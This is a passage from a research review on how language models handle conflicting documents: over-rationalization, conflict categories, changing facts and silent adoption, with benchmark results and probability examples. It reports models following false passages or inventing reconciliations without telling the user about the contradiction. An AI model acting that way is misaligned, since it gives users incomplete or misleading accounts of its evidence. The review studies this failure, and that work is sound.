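$$P(h \mid p) \ \ge\ P(e \mid p)\, P(h \mid p, e)$$

If the premise makes the explanation 90% likely, and the two together make the hypothesis 90% likely, then the premise alone makes the hypothesis at least 81% likely, so the premise and hypothesis don't contradict each other. A model can therefore get the full point only if the explanation changes how the judge reads an ambiguous premise, or if the pair is one of the 80 that the judge hadn't called contradictions, which were still in the training set of the original 275. Otherwise, it can get at most half a point, by adding something the premise doesn't support.

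Chan and colleagues tested the trained models only on detective stories, so any claim about the habits this training would produce is conjecture. Accuracy rose from 38.40% to as much as 43.47% on one set of murder mysteries, and from 22.51% to as much as 24.61% on another set of puzzles. But a model rewarded for every workable reconciliation, and never for reporting that two statements exclude each other, might learn to reconcile by default, even when one source is false. The training could also have the opposite effect, if a model that can generate more explanations is better at detecting when the one it favours is weak. Researchers could test this by running the trained and untrained models on contradictory documents and counting the unsupported reconciliations in their traces.

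### When the evidence supports both statements

Two different statements often don't conflict. *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) compares "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna" with "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna". Both pairs have the same grammar, but only the first conflicts, because a person has one birthplace and can visit many cities. A relation that allows only one value for each subject, such as "was born in", is called functional.

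Ritter and colleagues' program searched text from 117 million web pages for relations that seemed to allow only one value per subject, and then for subjects with more than one. They checked 8,844 of the resulting pairs by hand and found only 110 genuine contradictions, or 1.2%. The others had ordinary explanations. Mozart was born in both Salzburg and Austria, because Salzburg is in Austria. His cause of death was given as both renal failure and kidney failure, which mean the same thing. A person can be "born in" a year as well as a city. The John Smith born in 1883 and the John Smith born in 1997 were different men.

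The 1.2% isn't an estimate of how often retrieved documents agree, because the program compared short extracts without their context, and a quarter of the relations it picked weren't functional. The study is also much older than today's language models, but its account of where contradictions come from still applies. The two sentences about Mozart's birthplace contradict each other only when combined with some background knowledge: both are about the same Mozart, people are born once, and neither city contains the other. A model needs this kind of knowledge to tell real contradictions from apparent ones.

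In each of Ritter and colleagues' examples, the reconciliation rests on something a reader can check. This suggests a stricter test for justified reconciliation than Chan and colleagues' two conditions. The explanation must make both statements true, and the particular circumstance it relies on must have support. That support can come from the documents, from well-established knowledge, or from the circumstance being so common that it is a more likely cause of the disagreement than a mistake. When the only support is how common the circumstance is, the model should present the explanation as a guess.

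Whether a model can tell that conflicting statements are both true can depend on how much of the source documents it sees. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with dates that included 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles made clear that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the first release of a car. A model with only the snippets could give the same explanation, but it would be guessing.

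### Weighing a coincidence against a mistake

When the documents don't directly support a way to reconcile two conflicting sources, a model has to weigh the possibility that an unusual circumstance makes both right against the possibility that at least one is wrong. An example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose each of two sources is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. Assume also that any error produces exactly the conflict that the model sees. Both sources are right with probability 0.95², which is 0.9025, and at least one is wrong with probability 0.0975. Let *r* be the probability, before the model reads anything, of a circumstance that would make both conflicting statements true. Two correct sources can appear to conflict only in that circumstance, so

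$$P(\text{both true} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{0.9025\,r}{0.9025\,r + 0.0975}$$

For example, a staff list places Joan Petrie at Dunmore College, while a news item places her at Ashby Water. Both could be true if she is on secondment. If 0.5% of engineers like her are on secondment, the probability that both pages are true is about 4%. A model that says she is on secondment would then almost certainly be wrong, however natural the explanation sounds.

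Suppose that two undated pages name different people as principal of the college, and that there is perhaps a 20% chance that the post changed hands between the writing of the two pages. The probability that both pages were true when written is then about 65%. The two cases have the same form and equally reliable sources, and their probabilities differ only because changes of principal are much more common than secondments. With these error rates, "both true" becomes more likely than not once *r* passes about 11%.

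Evidence in the documents affects the probability that both pages are true by changing *r*. If the news item mentions Petrie's secondment, *r* is close to 1 and the probability rises to about 90%.

The result also depends on how reliable the sources are. With an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, the probability of the unsupported secondment rises from 4% to about 20%, because a mistake is also less likely. The calculation assumes that every error produces the observed conflict, which overstates the probability of a mistake, since a careless reporter could have named any employer. If only a tenth of errors produced this conflict, the secondment's probability would reach 32% at the 5% error rate. But the same correction applies to the secondment, which has to be to Ashby Water specifically, and that makes *r* smaller.

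Adding detail to an explanation makes it less probable but tends to make it more convincing. A secondment that the college arranged after a drought can't be more probable than a secondment. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that participants judging explanations for inconsistencies rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone, which is impossible. *Causal reasoning with mental models* gives an example in which someone pulls a trigger and the gun doesn't fire. People rated "someone unloaded the gun and so there were no bullets in it" as more probable than either half alone. A reader who judges a model's reconciliation by how coherent it is can make the same error, and so can a person who labels reasoning traces.

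### Five kinds of disagreement

The calculation allows for only two explanations of a disagreement: either a source is mistaken, or some circumstance makes both sources right. Real search results disagree in more ways. Cattan and colleagues sorted them into five categories, each with the response they think a person would give, and built a benchmark called CONFLICTS from 458 questions, with an average of about nine search results each. Two annotators with linguistic training independently assigned each question a category and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the outcome.

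| Category | Questions | Example | Response wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? Pages give "10th April 1912" and "April 1912". | Answer directly, without raising doubts. |
| Complementary information | 115 | What does CI mean in the police? Pages give "confidential informant" and "circle inspector". | Combine the answers, and don't present them as a debate. |
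| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Pages recommend it and warn against it. | Make the disagreement explicit and summarise each side neutrally. |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the most recent answer, and mention older ones if useful. |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? Pages give 4 April and 30 May 2017. | Ignore the false page and answer from reliable ones. |

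Answers are complementary if one person could accept them all, as with the two meanings of the abbreviation CI. The claims that fasting is and isn't advisable for the same patient are not complementary, because nobody could accept both. Under this rule, answers about two different people named Anne Hathaway would be complementary, so a model should mention both people, although ConflictBank's answer key accepts only one.

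Cattan and colleagues class outdated pages as incompatible because the pages can't all answer the question as asked today, even though a page that gives 35 countries may have been right when it was written. The same applies to the college with two principals. The model can be right that both pages were true, but if it only explains why they differ, it may not answer a user who wants to know who the principal is now.

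Models often confused the categories. Cattan and colleagues tested five models in 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right category for 65.3% of questions, and the worst did so for 53.1%. Labelling every question "no conflict" would have scored 35%. With an ordinary prompt, models gave the kind of response the researchers wanted 59% to 68% of the time, according to an LLM judge. When the prompt included the correct category, that rose to between 88% and 91%. Many of the poor responses therefore seem to come from misidentifying the type of disagreement.

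In their work on CONFLICTS, Cattan and colleagues print one model response that comes very close to over-rationalization. In answer to the *Prison Break* question, the model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April 2017 and "was released" on 30 May 2017. The researchers marked this as a failure because the model was trying to reconcile a correct page with a false one. Some programmes do have separate premiere and release dates, but here another page in the search results explains the disagreement. It gives 30 May as the date the season ended, so the false page had probably confused the last episode with the first.

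This is a single example, and the researchers didn't count such cases. They read 40 unsatisfactory responses from their best model, and over-rationalization isn't among the common errors they list. Those were giving only one of several complementary answers, presenting only or mostly one side of a dispute, and hedging when the answer was clear. This is weak evidence that over-rationalization was uncommon in this setting, because only five of the benchmark's questions involve a false page and the problem would have been hard to detect. There were so few probably because search engines rank misleading pages lower.

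Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, use the same five categories in a newer benchmark of 736 examples, 37 of them misinformation. Unlike CONFLICTS, their benchmark includes examples, 128 in all, in which the documents can't support an answer and the model should refuse, giving insufficient evidence as the reason. Cattan and colleagues had discarded 18 questions for which the search found nothing relevant.

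Petrie's two undated pages show why a model needs that option. Their disagreement could come from complementary information, outdated information or misinformation. Each category calls for a different answer, and the pages don't show which one applies. A model forced to choose one would have to assume a fact about Petrie that neither page contains.

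## Conflicts over facts that change with time

If two undated pages give Joan Petrie different employers, the easiest way to reconcile them is to suppose that she changed jobs. The same kind of explanation can reconcile almost any two statements about something that can change. It is often right for a footballer's club, but a model that used it to explain conflicting birthplaces would be over-rationalizing, because a person's birthplace never changes. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models use this distinction when a document contradicts their parametric knowledge. It measured how often models reason about change, which is closely related to over-rationalization but not the same thing.

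The distinction has a large effect on how likely the explanation is. Take two sources that are each wrong 5% of the time, as in the calculation for Petrie's secondment, and a kind of fact that changes λ times a year on average. The chance of at least one change in the Δ years between the sources is

$$r = 1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

If footballers change clubs every three years on average, *r* is 28% for pages written a year apart. By the earlier formula, the probability that both pages were right when written is then about 72%. For pages written a week apart, that probability is about 6%. For a birthplace, λ is zero, so the two pages can't both be right, however far apart they were written. A model therefore needs the kind of fact in dispute and the rough date of each source to estimate how likely it is that both were right.

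### Facts that changed in 2025

Wallat and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiRecentChanges from a December 2025 copy of Wikidata. They started with 18 kinds of fact that they considered stable, such as birthplaces and native languages, and 27 that change, such as sports teams and public offices. They included a changeable fact only if Wikidata dated it to 2025, after the training data ended for all but one of the models. This gave 2,380 updated facts, and they sampled a similar number of stable ones.

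For each fact, the language model Qwen-3-14B wrote one short passage supporting the true answer and another supporting a plausible false answer, which the researchers call counterfactual. Their example is a fact about the baseball player Juan Soto.

| Fact | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Updated: which team does Soto play for? | New York Mets. The model should accept this, because players change teams. | Chicago White Sox. Changeability doesn't help, because this move is as believable as the real one. |
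| Stable: where was Soto born? | Santo Domingo. This agrees with what the model learned. | Havana. The model should reject this, because birthplaces don't change. |

The researchers focus on two diagnostic conditions in which knowing whether a fact can change should help the model choose: updated facts paired with true passages, and stable facts paired with false ones.

The division into stable and updated facts is imprecise. The stable set includes 281 questions about citizenship, 234 about political parties and 135 about religion, all of which people sometimes change. These make up 27% of the set. As a check, the researchers had Qwen-3-14B classify the facts, and it labeled 32% of the stable ones as changeable. The updated set has a different problem with its 441 questions about which award someone received. A person can receive several awards, so the passage and the model's memory can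 both be right, as with Anne Hathaway's Emmy in ConflictBank.

The researchers tested eight openly available models, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Six of them write a reasoning trace. Each prompt contained one passage and a question without answer options. The researchers asked for an answer of a couple of words and a brief rationale. They told the model to consider whether the passage conflicted with the knowledge it had from training, and not to use the passage just because it was there.

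### Recognising that a fact can change, and using it

Because there were thousands of traces, the researchers used Qwen-3-14B as an LLM judge to identify those in which a model used a fact's changeability or stability as a reason to accept or reject the passage. With the standard prompt, the judge found such reasoning in 2.6% to 34.7% of traces on updated facts with true passages, depending on the model. On stable facts with false passages, the range was 0% to 1.3%.

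The judge's labels matched a human's on 47 of 50 traces (94%), which is a small sample. Its instructions were also inconsistent. They count awareness of the training cutoff as reasoning about change, but one worked example labels a trace that mentions the cutoff "false". This could have distorted the counts for updated facts in particular, because those facts postdate the cutoff.

To find out where the reasoning fails, Wallat and colleagues split it into three steps. The model has to notice that the passage contradicts its memory, recognise whether this kind of fact can change, and use that knowledge to accept or reject the passage. They took 1,000 traces per diagnostic condition from Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B and OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and the judge assessed each step separately.

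| Condition | Step | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, false passage | Conflict detected | 16.8% | 42.3% |
| | Changeability recognised | 16.9% | 79.0% |
| | Recognition used | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Updated fact, true passage | Conflict detected | 10.2% | 19.6% |
| | Changeability recognised | 29.4% | 90.9% |
| | Recognition used | 25.3% | 62.9% |

For stable facts, "changeability recognised" includes traces in which the model correctly wrote that the fact doesn't change. GPT-OSS-120B usually addressed whether a fact could change but hardly ever acted on it. Qwen-3-8B mostly failed earlier, because it rarely identified the conflict.

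The 42.3% detection rate understates how well GPT-OSS-120B noticed conflicts. The researchers chose the stable sample so that each model had answered half the questions correctly with no passage, and if a model doesn't know a fact, the passage may not contradict anything it believes. If GPT-OSS-120B detected conflicts only on facts it knew, it detected about 85% of the conflicts on those facts. The figure for Qwen-3-8B would be 34%.

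The results for updated facts are harder to interpret. A model was supposed to notice a conflict before it could use changeability to resolve it, but the judge found use far more often than detection. In at least 43% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the judge marked the model as using changeability to resolve a conflict but not as detecting one. This is probably because a model can write "my training ended in 2024 and players move, so I'll accept the passage" without recalling the player's old team. Such a trace contains only one account of where the player is, so the model has no conflict to resolve.

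It's also unclear which prompt produced these traces. The rates of reasoning from changeability are well above those for the standard prompt, under which GPT-OSS-120B reasoned this way in 20.0% of traces on updated facts with true passages. They are much closer to the rates for a prompt that told models to consider change.

### Why models still accept false passages

Given a false passage about a stable fact, GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer 57.8% of the time with the standard prompt, and Qwen-3-8B did so 87.2% of the time. These tests included facts that the model could not answer correctly without a passage, so it had little basis for rejecting a false one. GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer 43.0% of the time on facts it had answered correctly without a passage, and 77.4% of the time on the rest. This gap conflicts with Wallat and colleagues' conclusion that knowing the answer has little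 or no effect on whether models accept a passage, although the conclusion is roughly true of some smaller models.

They also suggest that the written reasoning may not affect the answer. There is a simpler possibility, which is that knowing a fact is stable doesn't reveal which source is wrong. Soto's birthplace can't have changed, so Santo Domingo and Havana can't both be right, but the mistake could still be in the model's memory. If the memory is right with probability *m*, the passage is right with probability *d*, and exactly one of them is right, then

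$$P(\text{memory right}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + d(1-m)}$$

GPT-OSS-120B answered 57.0% of the stable questions correctly closed-book. With *m* at 0.57 and a passage as reliable as a good encyclopedia (*d* = 0.95, for example), the memory is right only about 7% of the time when the two conflict. If the model's confidence in a particular birthplace is 99%, that figure rises to 84%. A model can therefore classify a fact as stable and still reasonably follow the passage, unless it has very high confidence in its memory or rates the passage as unreliable. The prompt did encourage doubt about the passages, and all the passages in this condition were false, but the model could not have determined this.

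A model could also give up its remembered answers more readily for changing facts without writing that it is doing so. There is little sign of this in WikiRecentChanges when the passages are false. GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer on 57.8% of stable facts and 60.6% of updated ones, while Qwen-3-8B did so on 87.2% and 86.2%, respectively.

In 2024, the benchmark paper DynamicQA found that changing facts were harder to override with a passage than stable ones, while another, MuLan, found them easier. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced each result on its own benchmark's data. Part of the disagreement probably arises because DynamicQA identifies changing facts by counting Wikipedia edits. Of its 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had only two edits, one more than the stable facts, and the second could have been a correction rather than a change in the fact.

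Model size also mattered. When Dey and colleagues ran MuLan's test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the middle one abandoned its answers about changing facts clearly more often than its answers about facts with a single fixed answer. At the other two sizes, the rates were almost identical. Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether a passage in the prompt reliably resolves this kind of conflict.

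### Telling models to consider change

Wallat and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. The first gave the current date and the model's training cutoff. The second also told the model to put "special emphasis" on whether the answer would change over time. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Measure | Standard prompt | With dates | With dates and emphasis on change |
|---|---|---|---|
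| Traces that use changeability, stable facts with false passages | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| False answers, stable facts with false passages | 57.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Traces that use changeability, updated facts with true passages | 20.0% | 24.6% | 60.6% |
| Correct answers, updated facts with true passages | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| False answers, updated facts with false passages | 60.6% | 65.5% | 74.1% |

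The prompt's emphasis on change made the model write about change far more but barely affected its false answers on stable facts. On facts that can change, correct answers rose by 10.8 points when the passage was true, but false answers rose by 13.5 points when it was false (last row). For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the increases were 20.1 and 24.2 points. The prompt made these models readier to believe any passage about a fact that can change. It could hardly have helped them tell true passages from false ones, since a move to the White Sox is as believable as a move to the Mets.

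Teaching models to consider that facts change creates a risk that they will accept false news about any changeable fact, because they may treat "It has probably changed since my training" as confirmation. The likelihood of change is a good reason for a model to doubt its memory, but it doesn't make a particular document true.

Stating a date for the passage changed how often models reasoned from changeability, and the direction depended on the date. On updated facts with true passages, Qwen-3-8B reasoned this way in 20.5% of traces when the prompt gave no document date, 27.0% when it dated the passage to 2023, and 11.1% when it dated the passage to 2025. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a model with knowledge from 2024 may use it to dismiss a passage from 2023 as outdated. Another possible explanation is that the models were trying to make sense of a passage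 that was dated 2023 but described events in 2025. The drop with the 2025 date could mean that an up-to-date source needs less discussion.

A document can also be older than the model's knowledge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to change correct answers. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models.

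### How often do models invent a change?

A model that over-rationalized about a stable fact by inventing a change would write something like "he must have become a New Zealander since then" in its trace. With the standard prompt, Wallat and colleagues found reasoning about whether a fact could change in at most 1.3% of any model's traces on stable facts with false passages. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.2%, or about five traces. Even these may include correct reasoning, such as rejecting Havana as a birthplace because birthplaces don't change.

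Invented changes therefore look rare in this experiment, even though more than a quarter of the stable questions were about citizenship, party or religion, where a change is easy to invent. They can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer 57.8% of the time. In most of those cases, the model was probably just following the passage.

The rate is low partly because models often didn't detect the conflict, so they couldn't explain it away. In the three-step analysis, GPT-OSS-120B used changeability in 3.5% of traces on stable facts and detected a conflict in 42.3%. If every use came in a trace with a detected conflict, changeability was used in about 8% of those traces. The equivalent figure for Qwen-3-8B is about 18%. These figures include correct uses, so the share of invented changes could be far smaller, but they still allow for more over-rationalization than the 1.3% rate does.

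The judge also counted only reasoning about change, but a model can reconcile two accounts in other ways. For example, one of the stable facts is that Bert Folkard was an Australian citizen, while the false passage describes a New Zealand marine biologist, "born and raised in Wellington". A later change of citizenship wouldn't fit that passage very well, but dual nationality or a second man called Bert Folkard would, and the judge would have counted neither explanation.

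### One passage or two accounts

The experiment's set-up may have kept reconciliation rare. A model saw one passage and had to recall the other account, which it often failed to do. It could then answer in two words without explaining the difference. Huo and colleagues reported more over-rationalization on temporal conflicts than on misinformation, but their prompt contained both accounts, which gives a model more reason to explain how they fit together. The studies also used different models and kinds of temporal conflict, so the prompt is only one possible reason for their different results.

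*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, supplies all the accounts as documents. Its 960 temporal questions have an average of just over two pieces of evidence each, many of them ConflictBank passages that the researchers explicitly dated. The researchers treat every piece as true at its own time, and the questions typically ask about a particular year. If the Dunmore College staff list were from 2019 and the news item about Ashby Water from 2024, a question might ask who employed Petrie in 2018. The model is right to read such evidence as "it was true then and has changed since", and its task is to work out which account applies.

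The best of seven models, OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 68.0% of the temporal questions correctly and 61.5% of those on misinformation, where some of the evidence is false. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 19.5% and 27.5% correctly. Many of the misinformation questions concern scientific claims, so the differences between the two sets of scores may partly reflect subject matter rather than the type of conflict. The scores also don't show how often a model treated a false document as valid by wrongly claiming that the fact had changed over time.

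To test whether models distinguish facts that can change from facts that can't, researchers could give them pairs of conflicting accounts, some about a person's club and others about a person's birthplace, and let them answer freely. They would then count the reasoning traces that explain the disagreement by saying the fact changed, and check each trace against the documents. Models that make the distinction would offer that explanation for clubs and almost never for birthplaces.

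## Contradictions that models leave unmentioned

In WikiRecentChanges, models that accepted a false passage often did not mention that it contradicted what they had learned. Other researchers have found the same omission when two documents contradict each other and when the facts of a single case conflict. Over-rationalization could be the cause, if a model explains the contradiction away before answering. But a model could also leave the contradiction out because it missed it, or because it noticed it and simply picked a side.

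### Early evidence from Wikipedia

For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) wrote 253 questions about passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as inconsistent. In one example, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to one passage, and two according to another. A correct answer had to give both numbers and make clear that the passages disagree. The researchers marked an answer incorrect if it presented both numbers as possible at the same time without mentioning the contradiction, which is close to over-rationalization.

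They graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions by hand. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Llama-3-70B, answered only 10.4% correctly. Between 81% and 94% of each model's answers were partly correct, usually because the model relied on one passage and ignored the other. At most 10.4% of any model's answers were marked incorrect, and some of those may have matched neither passage. The models therefore rarely merged the two passages openly, although a model that gave only one number could have reconciled them without showing this in its answer.

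Mistral-7B often gave both answers and then argued that one was wrong. Hou and colleagues describe this as an attempt to reconcile the passages, but it is closer to choosing one answer. It also caused errors in their LLM judge's marking. When the prompt told models to take contradictions into account, people marked 20.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge marked 39.6% correct. An LLM judge used to count cases of over-rationalization could make similar mistakes.

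The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly whether the passages contradicted each other. GPT-4 found and reasonably explained about 88% of the contradictions. But when the researchers edited the passages to agree, it recognised only 44% of them as consistent and made up conflicts in the rest. If half the passage pairs were contradictory, GPT-4's reports of a contradiction would be right only about 61% of the time. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise contradictions, unless it also raises few false alarms.

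### Calculating tax from contradictory facts

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, measured both rates on US tax cases. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and they filed separately, so Alice owed $6,621. The researchers added the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" without removing the statement that they filed separately, and GPT-5 mini still returned $6,621.

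They made 108 contradictory variants this way: 49 about marital status, 38 about filing status and 21 about dependents. Each prompt contained the relevant law and an instruction to return a dollar amount, or "null" if the facts didn't determine one. A model could therefore abstain but couldn't give a number with a warning.

In a separate call, the researchers gave the same model the same case and asked whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The model had to answer "none" (no problem), "missing" or "contradiction". The table gives averages over three runs. An amount counts as correct if it was within 10% of the right answer for the original case.

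| Model | Correct on original cases | Original answer despite contradiction | Abstained on contradiction | Flagged contradiction when verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 74.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 76.2% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 22.5% | 7.4% | 68.5% |
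| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 7.4% | 43.2% | 77.2% |

The first four models reason before answering. The other two answered directly, and may have done badly because the required format left them little room to work through the arithmetic.

The flags are much more informative than GPT-4's were in 2024, because the models wrongly flagged a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the original cases. If half of all cases were contradictory, a flag from any of the six models would be correct at least 93% of the time. The accurate models could therefore recognise most of these contradictions, but they seldom abstained because of them.

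Sadowski and Chudziak didn't record reasoning traces, so they couldn't tell whether a model had ignored the added sentence or explained it away. They suggest that a model can't continue when a fact is missing, but can continue from a contradiction by using either value. The models did abstain more often when a needed number was missing, in 27% to 92% of cases. But the missing facts were all numbers, while the contradictory ones were categories such as filing status, so the type of fact could explain some of the difference.

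The filing-status cases are some evidence against over-rationalization. A couple can't file both jointly and separately for the same year, so a model would need a strained explanation to make both sentences true. When verifying, the four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of these conflicts. But Kimi K2.5 never abstained on any contradiction, so it returned an amount for all 38 filing-status conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on about five of the 108 variants, so it returned an amount for at least 33 of the 38. This suggests that models probably don't need to reconcile contradictory facts to calculate an answer.

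Conflicts about dependents are easier to reconcile. The added sentence might state that a taxpayer with a child has no dependents. This can be true, because a child counts as a dependent only if it meets tests of age, residence and support. The accurate models flagged only 30% to 59% of these conflicts, but Sadowski and Chudziak don't treat all the rest as failures. A model that assumed the child had failed one of the tests would be making a guess that is reasonable under the law. If the case gave the child's age and living arrangements and the child passed every test, the same assumption would be over-rationalization.

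The models could also have chosen one statement over the other for good reasons. When the four accurate models gave an amount, it matched the original answer 68% to 80% of the time. If the choice made a large difference to the tax, a model that picked a statement at random would match the original answer only about half the time. The original statement may have fitted the rest of the case better, as a wedding date fits "married" better than "not married". A model that weighed those details would not be over-rationalizing, but it still left the reader unaware of the contradiction.

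### The contradiction gate

Sadowski and Chudziak turned the verifying call into a safeguard named the contradiction gate. The model solves the case as before, and a second call to the same model checks the facts. If it returns "contradiction", the system discards the amount and returns "null". The gate raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 70.7% and 83.0% across the six models. It also lowered accuracy on the original cases by 0 to 5.1 percentage points, because the check sometimes flagged a contradiction that wasn't there.

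The gate ignores the "missing" label because the models gave it to 80% of the original cases, often for leaving out a detail that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age. A system that abstained whenever the check found any fault would hardly ever answer.

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose that Pham Van and Tran's scoring applies, in which a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, and that any amount given for a contradictory case is wrong. If the gate makes the model abstain on an extra share *g* of contradictory cases and costs a share *k* of correct answers on consistent ones, it pays when the proportion *c* of contradictory cases satisfies

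$$c > \frac{k}{g+k}$$

For GPT-5 mini, *g* is 0.760 and *k* is 0.051, so the gate's gains outweigh its losses if more than about 6% of cases contain a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost no measurable accuracy, so for that model the gate is worth using even if almost no cases contain one.

The gate would work whether the solver had ignored the contradiction or explained it away, so its success doesn't show which happened. It does suggest that the task a model is given strongly affects whether it mentions a contradiction. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with conflicting instructions. The researchers told five small and medium-sized models to take on two opposing roles at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse decision-maker. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When given an ordinary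 task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, they didn't mention it in half of their responses. This isn't over-rationalization, because roles aren't evidence, but it shows that a model can leave a conflict unmentioned even when there are no facts to explain away.

### Silent and flagged adoption

When a document contradicts only what the model learned in training, the user can't see the contradiction unless the model mentions it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested whether five models would mention such contradictions: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the openly available Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

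The researchers started with 150 multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics. An LLM judged 142 suitable for building a conflict, and they kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a passage arguing for a plausible wrong answer, then rewrote it as a social media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper.

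One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest. His neck veins are swollen and his heart sounds are inaudible, but his breath sounds are normal. The right next step is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the false passages recommend draining the space around the lungs. The researchers paired these passages with requests such as expanding someone's study notes or updating a hospital's emergency protocol.

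These writing tasks used the 86 questions. A simpler multiple-choice test used a separate sample, which included questions from two older benchmarks and was also limited to questions that every model could answer without help. Each prompt in this test contained a false passage, and the model had to write a justification of two to four sentences before choosing an answer. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge.

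Luo and colleagues describe two ways a model can adopt the document's answer. In silent adoption, which was more common, the model follows the document without acknowledging a conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most noticeable in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway.

True silent adoption can't be over-rationalization, because a model that never registers a conflict has nothing to reconcile. But a model can also note a conflict in its trace and then leave it out of the justification the user would read. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek must sometimes have done this, since they noted the conflict substantially more often in their traces than in their justifications. Claude, by contrast, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its traces.

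Over-rationalization could explain some of these omissions. A model might write in its trace that the patient needs fluid drained from around the heart, then decide that the passage describes an earlier stage of the same treatment, and give the passage's answer without mentioning the conflict. It might also defer to the passage, or leave the conflict out because the prompt asked for a brief justification. Luo and colleagues labelled whether a trace mentioned the conflict, but not how the model handled it. Reading the traces that mention a conflict the justification leaves out would show how often the model invented a reconciliation.

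Readers of those traces would have to check where each explanation came from. The article about the stab wound includes an argument that breath sounds can seem normal early on, which explains away a sign that points to the right answer. A model that repeats this argument is following a misleading source. It would be over-rationalizing if it invented an unsupported explanation itself.

In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to keep the answer learned in training. Flagging may help a model resist a false document, since the model writes its justification before its answer. But a model that is already going to reject the document also has more reason to mention the conflict, because it has to justify departing from the text.

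The five models were also least likely to flag the documents that seemed most believable. On the high-stakes writing tasks, they flagged nearly all the articles they had rated as scientifically impossible, but only about 25% of those they had rated as already true. This fits Huo and colleagues' argument that models treat both sides as reasonable when a conflict is hard to see, but a simpler explanation is that the models believed the articles they rated as true and so had no conflict to report. Each model had picked the right answer from a list beforehand, but that is easier than recalling it while reading an article that argues for something else.

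### Scoring long answers

A long answer can include one contradiction and omit another. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores answers claim by claim. A language model splits the answer into short claims and compares each claim with each document separately, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

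If an answer has *n* claims, and *sᵢ* documents support claim *i* while *cᵢ* contradict it, the two scores are

$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of conflicted claims}}{n} \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{s_i+c_i}$$

Lower values are better for both CS-C and CS-R. In one example, a model wrote that the internet protocol IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure than its predecessor, IPv4. One document supported this and five contradicted it, so CS-C was 1 and CS-R was 5/6, or 0.83.

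On 2,293 test items, a system using Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly labelled 90% of the conflicted claims and 98% of the others. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from documents that disagreed on contentious topics, with 100 reports for each prompt. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, a "balanced" one asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a "super-balanced" one gave detailed rules for doing so. These are the CS-C scores.

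| Model | Ordinary prompt | Balanced | Super-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims were conflicted whichever prompt the models received. The balanced prompt lowered the score by less than two points, and Qwen's score was worse with the more detailed rules than with no guidance. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting alone may do little to make models acknowledge conflicts. They also suggest that the detailed rules may have led models to write sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y", which the scoring can penalise even when the whole report is balanced.

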